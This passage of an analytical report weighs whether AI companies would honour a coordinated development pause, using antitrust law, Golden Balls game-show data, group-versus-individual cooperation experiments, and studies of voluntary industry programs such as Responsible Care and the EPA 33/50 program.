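Without new legislation, the legally safest kind of pause is the one most like the Exeter markets where firms could not communicate, and in those markets groups of four firms showed almost no restraint. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

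Companies could reply that the agreement protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on safety grounds. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by dangerous test results, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

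Official guidance was already missing when Felstead wrote in June. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged the agencies to address cooperation on AI safety and security in the new guidelines.

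After the leaders' statements in September, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported that antitrust specialists feared a collective slowdown could be an unlawful agreement. Days later, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The legal risk is therefore real, although the accusation does not show that the companies had agreed on anything.

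AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies are protecting themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity in seeking safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A pause that kept the current leaders ahead would give these suspicions some basis, whatever the companies' motives.

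Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for all joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they have more room for such work than the debate suggests and describes several existing routes. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a range of antitrust experts' views. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

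Several of the experts favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter could let developers discuss a narrow pause in advance, and the Exeter results suggest that even a limited period of talk might have lasting benefits. But the letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

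## Very large stakes

The students who set prices in Exeter or kept tokens in Zurich played for small sums, while an AI developer that holds back could lose billions. Economists have often argued that people behave more selfishly when more money is at stake. The best evidence on large sums comes from television game shows in which the last two contestants each decide whether to share a pot of money or try to take all of it.

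### Split or steal

On the British show *Golden Balls*, the two finalists talked briefly and then chose "split" or "steal" at the same time.

| A contestant's choice | If the other splits | If the other steals |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Half the pot | Nothing |
| Steal | The whole pot | Nothing |

Stealing never pays less than splitting, and it pays twice as much if the other person splits. Two selfish contestants would therefore probably both steal and win nothing.

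*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes from 2007 to 2009. The average pot was £13,416 (more than $20,000), and the median was £4,300. About a fifth of the finalists played for more than a typical British worker earned in a year. In the episode with the largest pot, a trainee accountant took all £100,150 from an opponent who had chosen to split.

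Luck mostly determined the size of the pot. Contestants drew balls containing hidden amounts of up to £75,000, and every "killer" ball they drew cut the running total to a tenth. On quiz shows, by contrast, people who answer more questions play for larger pots, and those people may be more or less cooperative than other contestants.

Overall, 53 percent of finalists split. The share was 73 percent when the pot was £500 or less and fell to about 45 percent as the pots grew. It showed no clear further decline above £1,500, and people playing for a year's pay split about as often as people playing for a month's.

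Contestants were surprisingly generous with a pot of £500, which was more than a week's median pay and far more than most experiments offer. Van den Assem and colleagues call this the "big peanuts" effect, in which a substantial sum looks trivial beside the tens of thousands that the same show often pays. A contestant may decide that such a sum isn't worth looking greedy for on television.

The early episodes support this explanation. Before the final draw, the host always stressed the largest pot that was still possible. For a given actual pot, doubling that maximum made a contestant about 12 percentage points more likely to split, though the maximum no longer affected what they could win. The effect disappeared in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had watched the show and knew how large pots usually were.

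A Dutch show from 2002 with the same final choice had smaller prizes, and its median pot was €1,683. *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006) found that 43 percent of finalists in 69 episodes shared. The figure was 41 percent for pots below the median and 44 percent for those above it. So Dutch contestants often refused to share sums that might have seemed small on *Golden Balls*. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch pots depended on quiz answers and the shows differed in other ways.

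### Why a larger prize may not change the choice

Whether the size of the pot matters depends on why people cooperate. Belot and colleagues compare two motives. If a contestant dislikes unequal outcomes, and dislikes them twice as much when the pot is twice as large, the size of the pot doesn't affect whether they cooperate. If the contestant cooperates to avoid something unpleasant that doesn't grow with the pot, such as embarrassment, a large enough pot will outweigh it.

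If there is an even chance that the other contestant will split, splitting costs a quarter of the pot on average, which is £125 for a £500 pot and £25,000 for a £100,000 pot. A contestant who would give up £1,000 to avoid looking greedy should therefore split pots of up to £4,000 and steal larger ones.

If all contestants had a fixed price like this, and their prices were spread fairly evenly, cooperation should have kept falling as the pots grew. It did fall among the smaller pots, but then it leveled off. Many contestants who split large pots seem to have had either a motive to cooperate that grew with the sum or a rule against stealing that they did not weigh against money.

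AI executives may have both kinds of motive. Fear of embarrassment may be enough to make them keep a pledge that requires only a small sacrifice, but it is unlikely to grow as fast as the value of winning the race. A belief that cheating a cooperative rival is wrong, or fear of a catastrophe, could restrain them better when the stakes are very large.

### What contestants' promises predicted

Slightly more than half of the *Golden Balls* finalists explicitly promised to split, and those finalists were 31 percentage points more likely to split than the rest. Such a promise was the best single predictor of a contestant's choice, although, as in the trust games, cooperative people may have been more willing to promise.

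Whether a promise predicted sharing also depended on how it came about. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) reports that 40 percent of players on the Dutch show volunteered a promise, and that they were 50 percentage points more likely to share than players who did not. Promises made in answer to a direct question from the host did not predict sharing. In the earlier paper, all but one of the 20 players he asked said yes. The host said he asked mainly when there was time left to fill, so he was probably not singling out players he distrusted.

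*Malleable Lies* (2019), a later study of a high-stakes show, looked at the wording of such statements. Its premise is that people who intend to defect prefer statements they can later defend as true. "You can trust me" and "I'll split if you do" are both easier to defend than "I will split". As expected, contestants who attached conditions or only implied that they would cooperate were less likely to cooperate.

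By this standard, the signatures on the White House accord are weak evidence of what the companies will do, because a company that the president invites to sign is in much the same position as a contestant whom the host questions on air. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is closer to a volunteered promise. Its statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in a close race is malleable, since the company could consider a pause, reject it and still have told the truth.

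Conditional pledges are harder to judge. Contestants chose simultaneously, so those who promised to cooperate "if you do" could not check that condition before acting. A conditional pledge may be useful to a developer that can inspect its rivals. The condition is less suspicious if the developer says in advance what evidence would satisfy it and lets someone else decide whether that evidence exists.

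### Why contestants did not respond to promises

Although promises were informative, the people who heard them did not cooperate more. On *Golden Balls*, contestants were slightly less likely to split after the opponent had promised to, though the evidence for this was borderline. Both finalists split in 31 percent of episodes, little more than the 28 percent expected if their choices were paired at random. On the Dutch show, both shared in 19 percent, almost exactly what random pairing would produce.

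Van den Assem and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation may not be very important where people have to guess what others will do. This conclusion is the most serious challenge from high-stakes evidence to the idea that developers will hold back if they expect their rivals to. The researchers suspect that contestants could not tell what their opponents would do. When Belot and colleagues showed students clips from the Dutch show, the students rated contestants who went on to share as only seven points more likely to share than those who went on to grab.

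The payoffs offer another explanation. Suppose a contestant dislikes robbing someone who split as much as losing *g* pounds, and believes the other will split with probability *p*. For a pot of *X*, stealing brings an average gain of *p* × *X*/2 and an average cost of *p* × *g*. The contestant splits if

*p* × *g* > *p* × *X*/2,

and *p* cancels out. If the other person steals, the contestant gets nothing either way, so a promise gives even a sincere conditional cooperator no reason to change course. In the all-or-nothing Zurich game, contributing costs 12 tokens whatever the others do, which is why a player there needs some confidence in them.

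A contestant on the show who also hated being made a fool of would care what the other player was likely to do. Contestants showed no such response, which suggests that this feeling was weak or that they could not tell whom to trust. But a developer that holds back while its rivals race loses far more than a contestant who splits when the other player steals. Developers' choices, like those of the Zurich students, should therefore depend heavily on what they expect others to do.

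Contestants were about 21 percentage points less likely to split if their opponent had tried to vote them off the show in an earlier round. Only 28 finalists were in this position, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Earlier lies about the contents of the balls made no measurable difference, perhaps because contestants saw lying as part of the game. Developers may similarly tolerate a rival's marketing claims but cooperate less with a rival that has tried to harm them.

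### Experiments that raise the stakes

Researchers can also vary the stakes directly, often in poorer countries, where the same budget buys a larger incentive. In a one-shot public goods game from Visser's (2007) thesis on South Africa, *Fairness, Reciprocity and Inequality*, larger stakes did not significantly change how much people contributed. They did not significantly change how much people punished one another either, as Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008) report in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* These results leave room for a modest effect, but they don't support the view that people stop cooperating once real money is involved.

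In their review of earlier work, van den Assem and colleagues likewise find that stakes generally made no difference, even when they reached several months' wages. Cooperation also barely varied with the pot on *Friend or Foe*, an American show with the same final choice and average stakes of about $3,500.

The main exception is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other person rejects it, both get nothing. People seem more willing to accept a small share when the total is large. Refusing a tenth of $10 costs $1, but refusing a tenth of $10,000 costs $1,000. In most punishment experiments, players choose how much to spend on punishing, while rejecting an offer means giving up all of it. That might be why larger stakes reduced rejections but not punishment.

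The ultimatum result could matter when AI developers respond to a defector. A company that could punish a rival only by ending a profitable arrangement might tolerate more cheating as the arrangement became more valuable. Smaller penalties would be easier to carry out.

People still dispute what is fair when large sums are at stake. Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues (2015), in *Standing United or Falling Divided?*, studied a show on which three contestants had to agree who got each of three unequal shares of a jackpot. Those who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares and were less willing to give way. On the Dutch show, too, players who had earned more of the pot were less likely to share it. A leading AI company may feel equally entitled to keep an advantage it worked for, and its rivals may not accept that.

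### What television leaves out

In *Coöperatie in spelshows*, van den Assem and van Dolder regard game shows as a complement to laboratory and field studies because they combine clear rules with sums that no research budget could cover. But producers chose the *Golden Balls* contestants at auditions, partly to get a good mix of characters, and the contestants then voted two people out before the final. The overall cooperation rate of 53 percent may therefore not hold for other groups. The comparison between small and large pots is more reliable because all the finalists went through the same selection.

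The audience may have led some contestants to split to avoid looking greedy and others to steal to avoid looking naive. Public pledges by AI companies also have an audience, but secret training runs do not, so the show is a poor guide to what companies do when they think nobody is watching.

The finalists also played only once, and none of them could leave poorer than they arrived. A developer that misjudges its rivals could lose customers, investors and eventually the company. None of these studies put an organization's survival at risk or included anything like a catastrophe that harms every developer.

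### The size of the prize and the temptation to defect

Large stakes and strong temptation are different things. Temptation here means the extra gain from defecting while others hold back, divided by what each party gains when all hold back instead of all defecting. If a party earns *D* by defecting alone, *C* when everyone cooperates and *N* when nobody does, then

temptation = (*D* − *C*) / (*C* − *N*).

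The last three rows of the table use invented profits for two AI developers, on the assumption that a joint slowdown is worth 20 to each, mainly because it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

| Situation | *N* | *C* | *D* | Temptation | Minimum *δ* if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich game | 20 | 32 | 44 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *Golden Balls*, £1,000 pot | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *Golden Balls*, £100,000 pot | 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
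| Developers, few customers switch | 100 | 120 | 130 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Developers, many customers switch | 100 | 120 | 160 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Developers, defector gains a lasting lead | 100 | 120 | 220 | 5 | 0.83 |

Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the last two columns. Size alone therefore does not make a trillion-dollar industry harder to restrain than a small one, but the industry is harder to restrain if one company can take most of the trillion by moving first.

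*Golden Balls* tests only the first of these. The pot varied from a few pounds to £100,150, but the temptation was always 1. The evidence on stronger temptation comes from experiments with small sums. Ostrom's players broke their agreements more often when they had more tokens to invest, and people in other games matched their partners less often when defecting paid more. A developer close to a permanent lead would face both a very large prize and a very strong temptation, and none of these experiments combined the two.

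Customers can affect both the temptation to abandon restraint and the cost of keeping to it. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow the pace of development, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk of pacing had unsettled some of their startup customers. It was not yet clear how the pledges would affect the two companies' planned public offerings. If talk alone can worry customers, the September statements carried some commercial cost, which makes them slightly better evidence of intent than cheap talk would be.

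How much this weakens restraint depends on where worried customers can go. If they move to a rival that is still racing, the rival gains the business that the careful company loses, and the temptation to defect rises. If all the leading developers slow down together, customers have fewer places to go. Each company should therefore lose less business from a joint announcement than from making the same announcement alone, provided that no close competitor stays out.

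The big peanuts effect is also a reason for caution in interpreting early sacrifices. A six-week delay may cost more than most companies ever earn and still look small to a developer that investors expect to be worth over a trillion dollars, as a £500 pot did to contestants. The developer may accept the delay partly because it still has so much more to win. Its acceptance would then be weak evidence of how it would act when a lasting lead was within reach. The *Golden Balls* figures suggest that a larger prize would lead some cooperators to defect, while many others would still cooperate. The figures cannot show how many would do so if the temptation were five times as strong.

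## Managers, professionals and groups compared with students

The finalists on *Golden Balls*, like the students in Zurich, decided for themselves and kept whatever they won. When an AI developer slows down, executives and directors make the decision, and investors, employees and customers bear part of the loss. Results from students could therefore mislead. There is little evidence that business people are more selfish than students, but there is a good deal of evidence that people behave differently when they decide as a group on behalf of others.

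### How professionals compare with students

Fréchette's *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (2014) summarizes 13 studies that gave the same task to undergraduates and to people with relevant work experience. In nine, the professionals responded to the incentives much as the students did. In the other four, the professionals were more often further than the students from the predictions of standard theory than closer to them.

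In public goods games, professionals usually contributed more than students. In one game, nurses and students received the good only if their group's total contributions reached a threshold. Students' contributions started near the threshold but fell well below it with experience, while nurses' contributions started far above it and ended close to it. Japanese shrimp fishermen also contributed more than students to a public good with no threshold. Contributions did not decline over time among fishermen who shared income and expenses, though people who choose that arrangement may already be unusually cooperative.

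Students may be more selfish than most people. In an Oxford experiment that Fréchette reviews, they were less generous than local residents and non-academic university staff. But contributions to a public good fell among both students and non-students, and by the tenth round the difference was no longer statistically significant. Fréchette suspects that confusion explains part of the gap, since fewer of the non-students understood the instructions.

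Work experience can also mislead people. In 1985, Burns had nine wool buyers and nine students bid in auctions where prices fell sharply during each session. Seven of the buyers did not notice, because in their trade a lower price can mean that the wool is different, and they earned much less than the students. An AI executive might similarly bring habits from ordinary software competition to a race in which finishing first could harm the winner.

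Experienced bidders from the construction industry made the same kind of loss-making bids as students. Researchers interviewed them about how they stayed in business and found that industry practices limited their losses. An industry's success may therefore depend as much on its rules as on its managers' judgment.

### Chief executives in a trust game

*The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) compared 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills with 126 students. Each participant received 10 units and was paired with an anonymous partner. The first player could send any number of units to the second, who received three for each one sent and chose how many to return. The first player also stated how much they wanted back. In another version, the first player could threaten a fine of 4 units if the second returned less than requested. A unit was worth $2 to the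 executives and 20 cents to the students.

| Situation | Units executives sent | Share of the tripled amount executives returned | Units students sent | Share of the tripled amount students returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 5.9 | 44% | 4.0 | 32% |
| Fine available, but first player did not threaten it | 8.5 | 61% | 7.4 | 53% |
| First player threatened the fine | 6.5 | 33% | 4.4 | 35% |

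With no fine available, selfish players would have sent and returned nothing. The executives trusted more than the students and returned more of what they received.

In both groups, second players returned much less when the first player threatened the fine than when the first player chose not to. Even so, 60 percent of the executives and 80 percent of the students used the threat. Fehr and List suggest that people took the threat as hostile and the decision to forgo it as a sign of trust. The fine was also too small to enforce most requests. Executives who threatened it sent 6.5 units on average and asked for about two-thirds of the tripled amount, or roughly 13 units, so a selfish partner would have preferred to pay the fine of 4 units. The result is therefore evidence against using weak threats, but weaker evidence about penalties large enough to deter.

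The executives were older, wealthier and more often male than the students, so their jobs may not explain the difference. They also worked in the same trade, and most took part at its annual conference, which may have made them more willing to trust one another. Each played with $20 from the researchers, and a chief executive who is generous with that money may not feel entitled to give up billions that belong to investors.

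### Managers who compete with each other

In *Communication in Cournot competition*, Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014) had managers and students choose quantities in markets with two or three firms. Some players could send only standardized messages, while others could communicate freely. With standardized messages, managers produced less than students, which means they colluded more. With free communication, the two groups did not differ.

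Students colluded slightly better when they could communicate freely, but managers behaved much the same whether or not they could. The managers' result is a mild reason to expect standard pledges to work better among executives than among students, for whom ready-made promises did little in the trust games. *Pre-play communication in Cournot competition*, an earlier version of the study, reports that communication widened the difference between managers and students in markets with two firms and narrowed it in markets with three.

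The managers may have shown more restraint than the students because they knew from experience that flooding a market lowers everyone's profits, not because they were kinder. If so, their restraint would carry over to AI only where developers also profit from holding back together.

### Bankers reminded of their profession

People may also behave differently at work than in private. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. About half first answered questions about their job, and the rest answered questions about their leisure time. Each employee then tossed a coin repeatedly and reported the results, which nobody checked. They could gain up to $200 by lying.

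The bankers who had been thinking about leisure were honest on average, while those who had been thinking about work were significantly less honest. The questions were assigned at random, so the difference cannot come from dishonest people choosing to work in banks. Results from 80 employees of other banks were similar, but 133 people from other industries were no less honest after thinking about their jobs.

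Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the test with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They found some cheating, but no significant increase when bankers thought about their work.

The two teams disagree about why their results differ. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their staff take part (Ritter 2019, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*). They added that the bank they had studied was involved in trading and investment, whereas the new participants worked in commercial banking. Rahwan and colleagues had approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better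 Than Their Reputation*. They accept that this may have biased their sample.

The reminder may also have failed in the Middle East. The researchers checked this by asking participants to complete words with missing letters. Of the 71 bankers who had just answered questions about their job, 47 completed one word as "clock" and only two bankers completed it as "stock". But a similar check indicated that the reminder had worked in the Asia-Pacific sample, which was nearly five times as large as the sample from the original bank.

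The evidence does not support the claim that business roles generally make people dishonest, though the culture of a particular company might. Private coin tosses also test honesty rather than cooperation with a rival. If staff at an AI company see themselves as the careful ones, thinking about work could encourage restraint, but it could equally strengthen their belief that their company has to win.

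### Why groups compete more than individuals

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combines 130 comparisons of individuals and groups in situations that mix common and conflicting interests, as the prisoner's dilemma does. Groups were generally more competitive than individuals. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews evidence from other games, which is mostly consistent with this finding. In trust games, groups of three sent less money than individuals did, and groups also returned less.

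One explanation is that groups fear the other side will be greedy and want to protect themselves. In trust games, they also expect to get less back than individuals do. A board may therefore refuse to cooperate where an individual would agree, even if the individual cares no more about fairness, because the board trusts the other side less.

Another motive is greed, because members can support each other in putting their own side first. Garza, Becker and Kugler separated the two motives by comparing three games. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other does. In chicken, both sides do worst when both compete, so fear is a reason to give way.

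| Game | Greed favors competing | Fear favors competing | Difference between groups and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Largest |
| Chicken | Yes | No | Smaller |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Smaller |

Groups were more competitive in all three games, so either fear or greed alone seems to be enough to produce a difference. If AI developers would all prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race, fear is the only obstacle, and reliable evidence about rivals could remove much of it. If one of them could gain a lasting lead by defecting, greed would also be an obstacle.

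People in groups also have excuses for selfish choices. Outsiders often cannot tell who argued for such a choice, and under majority rule nobody has to take responsibility for the result. Two experiments with the dictator game fit this explanation. In one, pairs whom the researchers called to the front of the room to collect their money gave more than individuals did. In the other, groups of three discussed the decision by computer and gave less than individuals did. The experiments differed in several ways, so anonymity may not fully explain the contrasting results.

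A group can be less cooperative than its average member. Morgan and Tindale found that when a single member wanted to defect, the group defected in more than half of cases. Suppose each of three directors has an independent 70 percent chance of favoring restraint. All three favor it 34 percent of the time, and exactly one objects 44 percent of the time. If the majority always prevailed, the company would choose restraint 78 percent of the time. If a lone objector prevailed in half of cases, the company would choose restraint only 56 percent of the time, less than the 70 percent expected if one director decided alone.

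Wildschut and colleagues found that the difference between groups and individuals was larger when the two sides could communicate freely and when the conflict of interest was severe, as it would be between developers close to a decisive lead. Talk greatly reduces competition between individuals, but groups are less likely to believe what the other side tells them. A meeting between two companies may therefore achieve less than the large benefits of talk among students suggest.

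The difference was smaller when the experimenter made opponents reciprocate than when opponents always cooperated. Groups may be quick to exploit a partner who cooperates unconditionally but respond better to one who reciprocates. This favors making promises conditional on a rival's conduct, at least where each side can see what the other did.

### Better reasoning, for better or worse

Groups also tend to understand games better than individuals do. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups were better at seeing a game from the other player's position and applied what they had learned to similar games. In guessing games, where success depends on anticipating others, groups started no better than individuals but learned faster.

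Whether this helps cooperation depends on the game. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share or pass and let the total grow. A player who passes loses money if the other then stops. Backward induction implies that selfish players should stop at once. Groups stopped significantly earlier than individuals, which could be due to better reasoning, lower trust or both. By stopping earlier, they lost gains that both sides could have made by continuing.

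But groups can do better than individuals when restraint is in the group's own interest. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter studied six coordination games and found that teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals and earned more. Müller and Tan studied markets in which one firm chose its output before the other. Groups that moved first produced less than individuals who moved first, and less than standard theory predicts.

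In an experiment by Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans, groups planned further ahead than individuals when they had a resource to themselves, but competed harder when several users could draw on it. An AI company may likewise plan well for its own future and still fail to hold back alongside its rivals. Conversable Economist's *Are groups more rational than individuals* (2012) describes a similar conclusion by Charness and Sutter, that groups often act more rationally and selfishly but don't always benefit from it.

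### Whose willingness counts in an AI company

A chief executive's personal willingness to hold back is weak evidence of what the company will do. The Costa Rican executives were more cooperative than students, but they did not have to persuade a board. A leader who wants to match a rival's restraint may face directors who expect the rival to cheat, or a single determined objector. A promise that the board has formally adopted should be better evidence than the same promise in an essay by the chief executive.

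Making directors answer to someone could increase or reduce restraint, depending on whom they answer to. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual—Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, Van Horen and Hart, 2015) links accountability to more competition between groups, because members feel pressure to favor their own side. Directors who have to justify a delay to investors face this kind of pressure. Publishing each director's vote on a safety commitment would also expose them to public criticism and make it harder to hide behind a collective decision.

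Employees might instead push their company to cooperate more with its rivals, but these experiments did not test whether they can succeed. The open letter of July 2026 shows that some employees want slower development, but it is weaker evidence of what their employers will do.

The laboratory groups were also much simpler than companies, and many had only two or three members, who had to agree on one choice. A company whose chief executive dominates the board may behave more like an individual. A company with many departments may find it harder to hide a broken promise from its own staff. But if companies share the distrust that groups show in the laboratory, outside verification matters more to them than it would to students. A board could correctly conclude that a joint slowdown would benefit the company and still reject it for fear that rivals would cheat.

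## Field evidence: commons users and firms in voluntary programmes

Villagers who share forests in Ethiopia provide the best evidence on whether people who match others' contributions in a game also cooperate when their livelihood is involved. There is no equivalent study of companies, but economists have followed thousands of American factories through voluntary programs to reduce pollution and accidents.

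### Conditional cooperators in Ethiopian forests

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups of forest users, each managing its own stretch of forest. A household that cut young trees or let cattle graze among them kept the benefit, while the whole group bore the loss. The researchers had 679 members play a one-shot public goods game in anonymous pairs, using the strategy method. They then compared each group's answers with the number of young trees in its forest and the time its members spent on patrol.

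About a third of the participants were conditional cooperators, but the share ranged from zero to nearly nine in ten across groups. Groups with more conditional cooperators had more young trees per hectare. Conditional cooperators also patrolled more than free riders, which helps explain the link. Patrolling takes a member's time but protects everyone's trees, and by deterring free riders it gives other members less reason to stop cooperating.

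The groups were already managing their forests when they played the game, so their success may have made them more cooperative, as well as resulting from cooperation. Rustagi's later work, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, accounts for how the groups formed and how they differed beforehand. Groups with both formal rules and cooperative values had better forests than groups with only one or neither.

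These results concern individual people rather than firms. The villagers who filled in the contribution tables also used the forest, patrolled it and lived with the consequences, but no one person decides for a company. The Ethiopian study also had 49 groups to compare, while there is only one group of leading AI developers.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies that join a voluntary program differ from those that stay out, and in a simple comparison that difference can look like an effect of the program. This is selection bias. Suppose a program has no effect, but the companies that join would have cut pollution by 10 percent anyway and the others by 4 percent. The program will seem to have cut pollution by 6 percentage points. If instead companies whose pollution is hard to cut join to improve their image, a useful program can look harmful.

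One remedy is to compare each company with itself before and after it joined, which removes differences that don't change over time. But this works only if enough companies join or leave during the study. Another is to find an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join without otherwise affecting the pollution being measured. An early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of the chemical industry, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join a program, which would enroll its Louisiana plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

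This reasoning assumes that cleaner methods don't spread from one plant to the other. Bi and Mullally (2021), in *Does Peer Adoption Increase the Diffusion of Pollution Prevention Practices?*, found that they do spread within companies. Such spread would make the program look better than it was in the Dow example.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with an unfavorable view of the industry rose from 40 percent in 1980 to 58 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets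 and graded their own progress.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared emissions at 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting chemicals by toxicity and adjusting for facility size and line of business. Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. They then improved more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company's record as a member with its record as a nonmember, but that test relied on the few companies that joined late or left early.

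Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster after the program began than before it, while nonmembers began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

Later studies corrected for selection with instrumental variables or other methods. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined safety. The association required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether this requirement reduced emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation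 of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether it reduced accidents.

| Study | What changed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Membership, 1988–2001 | Pollution 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, using instruments | Membership, 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, matching similar plants | Membership, 1988–2001 | 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
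| Vidovic and colleagues | Outside certification | No discernible effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | Outside certification | No significant effect on accidents |

The size of the safety benefit is uncertain, since one estimate is more than four times the other. Both suggest fewer accidents, but none of the studies found that the program reduced pollution. Self-interest may explain the difference, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant and makes the news, while people outside the company bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If AI developers behave similarly, voluntary programs might improve their protection against theft or embarrassing failures without slowing development.

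The certification results give reason for caution about outside audits. Responsible Care's codes prescribed management practices, not emission levels, so an auditor could approve a company that followed every practice and polluted as much as before. Audits of AI companies would have the same limit if the companies had promised only to have a process for managing risk.

### Programs run by governments and outside bodies

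In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join its 33/50 program, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They faced no penalty for dropping out and did not have to set their own numerical targets. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50 percent goal a year early, though the agency measured progress from 1988, three years before the program began.

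Economists still disagree about how much of the decline in toxic releases the 33/50 program caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, corrected for selection and found that joining reduced chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the program.

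The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, therefore looked at individual plants and found that participants cut releases faster. But Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used data on individual plants and found no effect. Among 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, they compared plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not. This excludes differences between companies that joined and companies that didn't, but it would also miss any improvement that a parent company made at all its plants.

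Even the favorable result is weak evidence of cooperation, because a selfish company would have joined too. Khanna and Damon found that joining lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits, and that public recognition and lower legal and regulatory costs were strong reasons to join.

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and outside auditors certify the facilities that meet it. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, found that among more than 3,000 facilities, certified ones reduced emissions more than others, after accounting for their earlier records and for differences in which facilities chose to certify. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found, in a sample of about 3,700 facilities, that joining also improved compliance with government rules. Other studies of the standard have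 found mixed results.

Potoski and Prakash describe such programmes as clubs whose good reputation benefits only members. That gives companies a selfish reason to join and to keep their certificate. A slowdown in AI would benefit outsiders too, so a certificate could help only if customers, recruits or governments treated certified developers better.

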